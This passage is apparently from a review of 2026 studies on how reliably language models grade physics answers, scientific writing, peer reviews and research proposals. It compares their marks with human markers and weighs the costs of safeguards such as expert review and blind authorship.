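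Another 37 comments were about AI reviewers saying something was missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of air pollution hadn't corrected a known bias in climate models, although the paper had an equation for doing so. Kim and colleagues think agents lose such details when they summarise long files to save space.

### Marking physics work

LLM judges do best when a task has a clear target. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had up to five models mark work that people had already marked. They measured how closely the models' ranking of the work by quality matched the human markers' ranking, using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

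| Work | Help given to the models | Rank correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|
| 771 university exam answers | None | 0.61 to 0.69 |
| 1,151 school and textbook answers | None | 0.72 to 0.85 |
| The same answers | Correct solution | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| The same answers | False solution | 0.59 to 0.74 |
| 1,400 scientific plots | Scoring guidance | 0.84 to 0.91 |
| 55 sets of five short essays | None | −0.01 to 0.15 |
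| The same essays | Guidance and marked examples | −0.02 to 0.11 |

The exam, school and textbook answers came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the models might agree less with human markers on students' work.

The researchers made the false solutions by, for example, changing a sign or multiplying a number by ten. With these solutions, the models' average mark was off by 32% of the available marks, compared with 13% with no solution and 8% with the correct one. Yeadon and colleagues conclude that models defer to the reference instead of checking the physics. The prompt encouraged this by telling the models to mark strictly against the solution, but many benchmarks also instruct their judges to compare an answer with a reference. An LLM judge is therefore a poor safeguard against wrong reference solutions like those in the physics benchmarks.

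The models could also be wrong when they all agreed. One question asked how much longer a 100-metre football pitch is than a 100-yard one. All five models gave no marks for the correct answer, 9.361 yards, because the textbook rounds it to 9.4. On another question, all five gave full marks for a force of about 4.2 million newtons on the bottom of a swimming pool. The expected answer was 28 million, because the total force includes the force from the pressure of the air above the water.

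When grading without a reference solution, all five models gave full marks to 13 answers that people had given zero, and zero to 9 answers that people had given full marks. When the models had the correct solution, the first number fell to 2 but the second rose to 12. A reference solution helps a model reject a plausible wrong number, but it can also make the model less likely to accept a correct answer in a different form.

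#### Essays without a stable ranking

Five experienced markers read every essay, and the average rank correlation between two of them was only 0.05. The markers shared hardly any common ranking for a model to match, so the study can't show whether the models were bad judges of essays.

After the models had seen marked examples, their combined mark was within 3.2 points of the human average on a 100-point scale, while two human markers differed by 6.8 points on average. This doesn't show that the models were better markers, because the individual human marks were almost unrelated and averaging five of them cancelled most of the variation. By a rough estimate from the published spread, a program that gave every script the overall average of 66 would be off by only about two points.

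#### Partial credit

A grader can also rank work well and still give the wrong marks. Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, had models grade GPT-4o's solutions to 18 university physics questions against a mark scheme, then fitted a straight line to the relation between human and AI marks. The last two columns give the AI mark that this line predicts for a poor solution and a perfect one:

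| Grader | Correlation with human marks | Human mark of 20% | Human mark of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.46 | 90% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.92 | 44% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.92 | 28% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.87 | 21% | 98% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini have the same correlation, but GPT-5.1 marks poor work far more generously. Better models account for only part of the improvement since o1. The older models graded three solutions in one prompt, where the first could influence the marks for the others, while the newer ones graded each solution separately.

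Handwritten solutions with mistakes remained difficult to grade. In one, the student used 0.16 m for a distance that the question gave as 0.15 m. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated this as a small slip and awarded four marks out of five, but the human marker awarded one because later steps depended on the number. Donaldson and colleagues acknowledge that another person might have marked it differently.

### Models trained to judge scientific writing

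A reward model is trained to score the output of other models, usually so that they can learn from the scores. In *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation*, Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) trained a small one, called SciRM-Ref, to follow whatever criteria appear in its prompt. The first stage of training rewarded the model for giving the same score as the reference label. The second stage had it reconsider its own reasoning, with the largest reward for correcting a wrong score and the largest penalty for changing a correct one.

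| Task | Accuracy before training | SciRM-Ref | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging related-work sections | 76% | 83% | 83% |
| Judging how useful a peer review is | 49% | 69% | 59% |
| Comparing verdicts on novelty (not in training) | 71% | 74% | 74% |
| Judging revised paragraphs (not in training) | 73% | 78% | 80% |

The result for peer reviews is impressive for a model with only seven billion parameters, but the novelty result is much weaker than it looks. The task is to decide whether two summaries reach the same verdict on a paper's novelty. They do in 56 of the 76 cases, so a program that always answered "the same" would also score 74%, with a kappa of zero.

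These tasks check the text, for instance whether a sentence agrees with the paper it cites, but not whether the experiments took place. A separate study, *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), found that AI reviewers can accept fabricated papers, often after raising integrity concerns.

### Choosing between research proposals

A research proposal has no results to check it against yet, so its graders can rely only on other people's judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models share the preferences of AI safety researchers. Working alone, ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

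The researchers often disagreed. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference matched that of someone outside their discussion pair 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion alone didn't raise this agreement, which was 49% across all preferences afterwards, but it was 68% for preferences held with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only confident preferences with a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. For the remaining 92 pairs of proposals, they estimate that another researcher would agree with the label 77% of the time.

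Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, chose the preferred proposal in 60% of pairs. That is barely distinguishable from chance, since random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60% on a set this small. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of agents.

The models' errors seem to come partly from using the wrong criterion. In 18 of the 92 pairs, both proposals were written for the same question. Graders were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered it, but the models did anyway. Fable scored 69% on the other 74 pairs, which implies that it judged only about a quarter of the 18 correctly. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

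The labels are uncertain because each is one researcher's preference, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which was better. At first, the researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. A low score therefore shows that a model disagrees with these researchers' quick judgements, not necessarily that it can't recognise good research.

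### What each safeguard costs

Evaluators can make grading more reliable in several ways, but each deals with a different kind of error:

| Safeguard | Error it reduces | Cost or side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Experts from the same subfield | Mistaking normal practice for a flaw, or missing a specialist error | Few people qualify, and they may share unstated assumptions |
| Hidden authorship | Prejudice for or against AI work | Preparing the papers takes time, and style can still reveal the author |
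| Criteria fixed in advance | Standards that change from one paper to the next | A mistake in the criteria affects every grade |
| Second independent check | One grader's slips and personal taste | Up to twice the work, with little protection against shared errors |
| Access to code and data | Claims that don't match what the authors did | Hours of reading or computing, and some data are confidential |

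Grading by specialists takes a lot of time. The 45 scientists spent 469 hours producing 109 assessments of papers, or more than four hours per assessment, even though they were only judging existing reviews.

Hiding the author's name works better for people than for models. The human markers in the essay study didn't know who had written each essay and gave almost the same average mark to human and AI work (66.2 and 66.4). The models usually gave lower marks to the AI-written essays, so something in the text must have affected them.

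A mark scheme doesn't help every grader. In Donaldson and colleagues' first round of tests, it raised o3-mini's correlation with human marks from 0.76 to 0.84 but lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 0.83 to 0.62.

A second grader helps more when its mistakes are independent of the first's. If two graders each miss a certain kind of flaw 20% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 4% of the time. That rises to 20% if they always miss it in the same cases. Because AI reviewers overlap so much, a human and an AI reviewer are probably a better pair than two AI reviewers.

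An AI reviewer can add most to a human one by checking code. Half of the 82 papers came with 18 or more code files, and one had 8,285. One scientist was impressed that GPT-5.2 had compared a paper's central formula with its code, which the scientist seldom does because it takes so long. GPT-5.2 found that the text and the published algorithm described the formula differently, which none of the paper's other reviewers had noticed.
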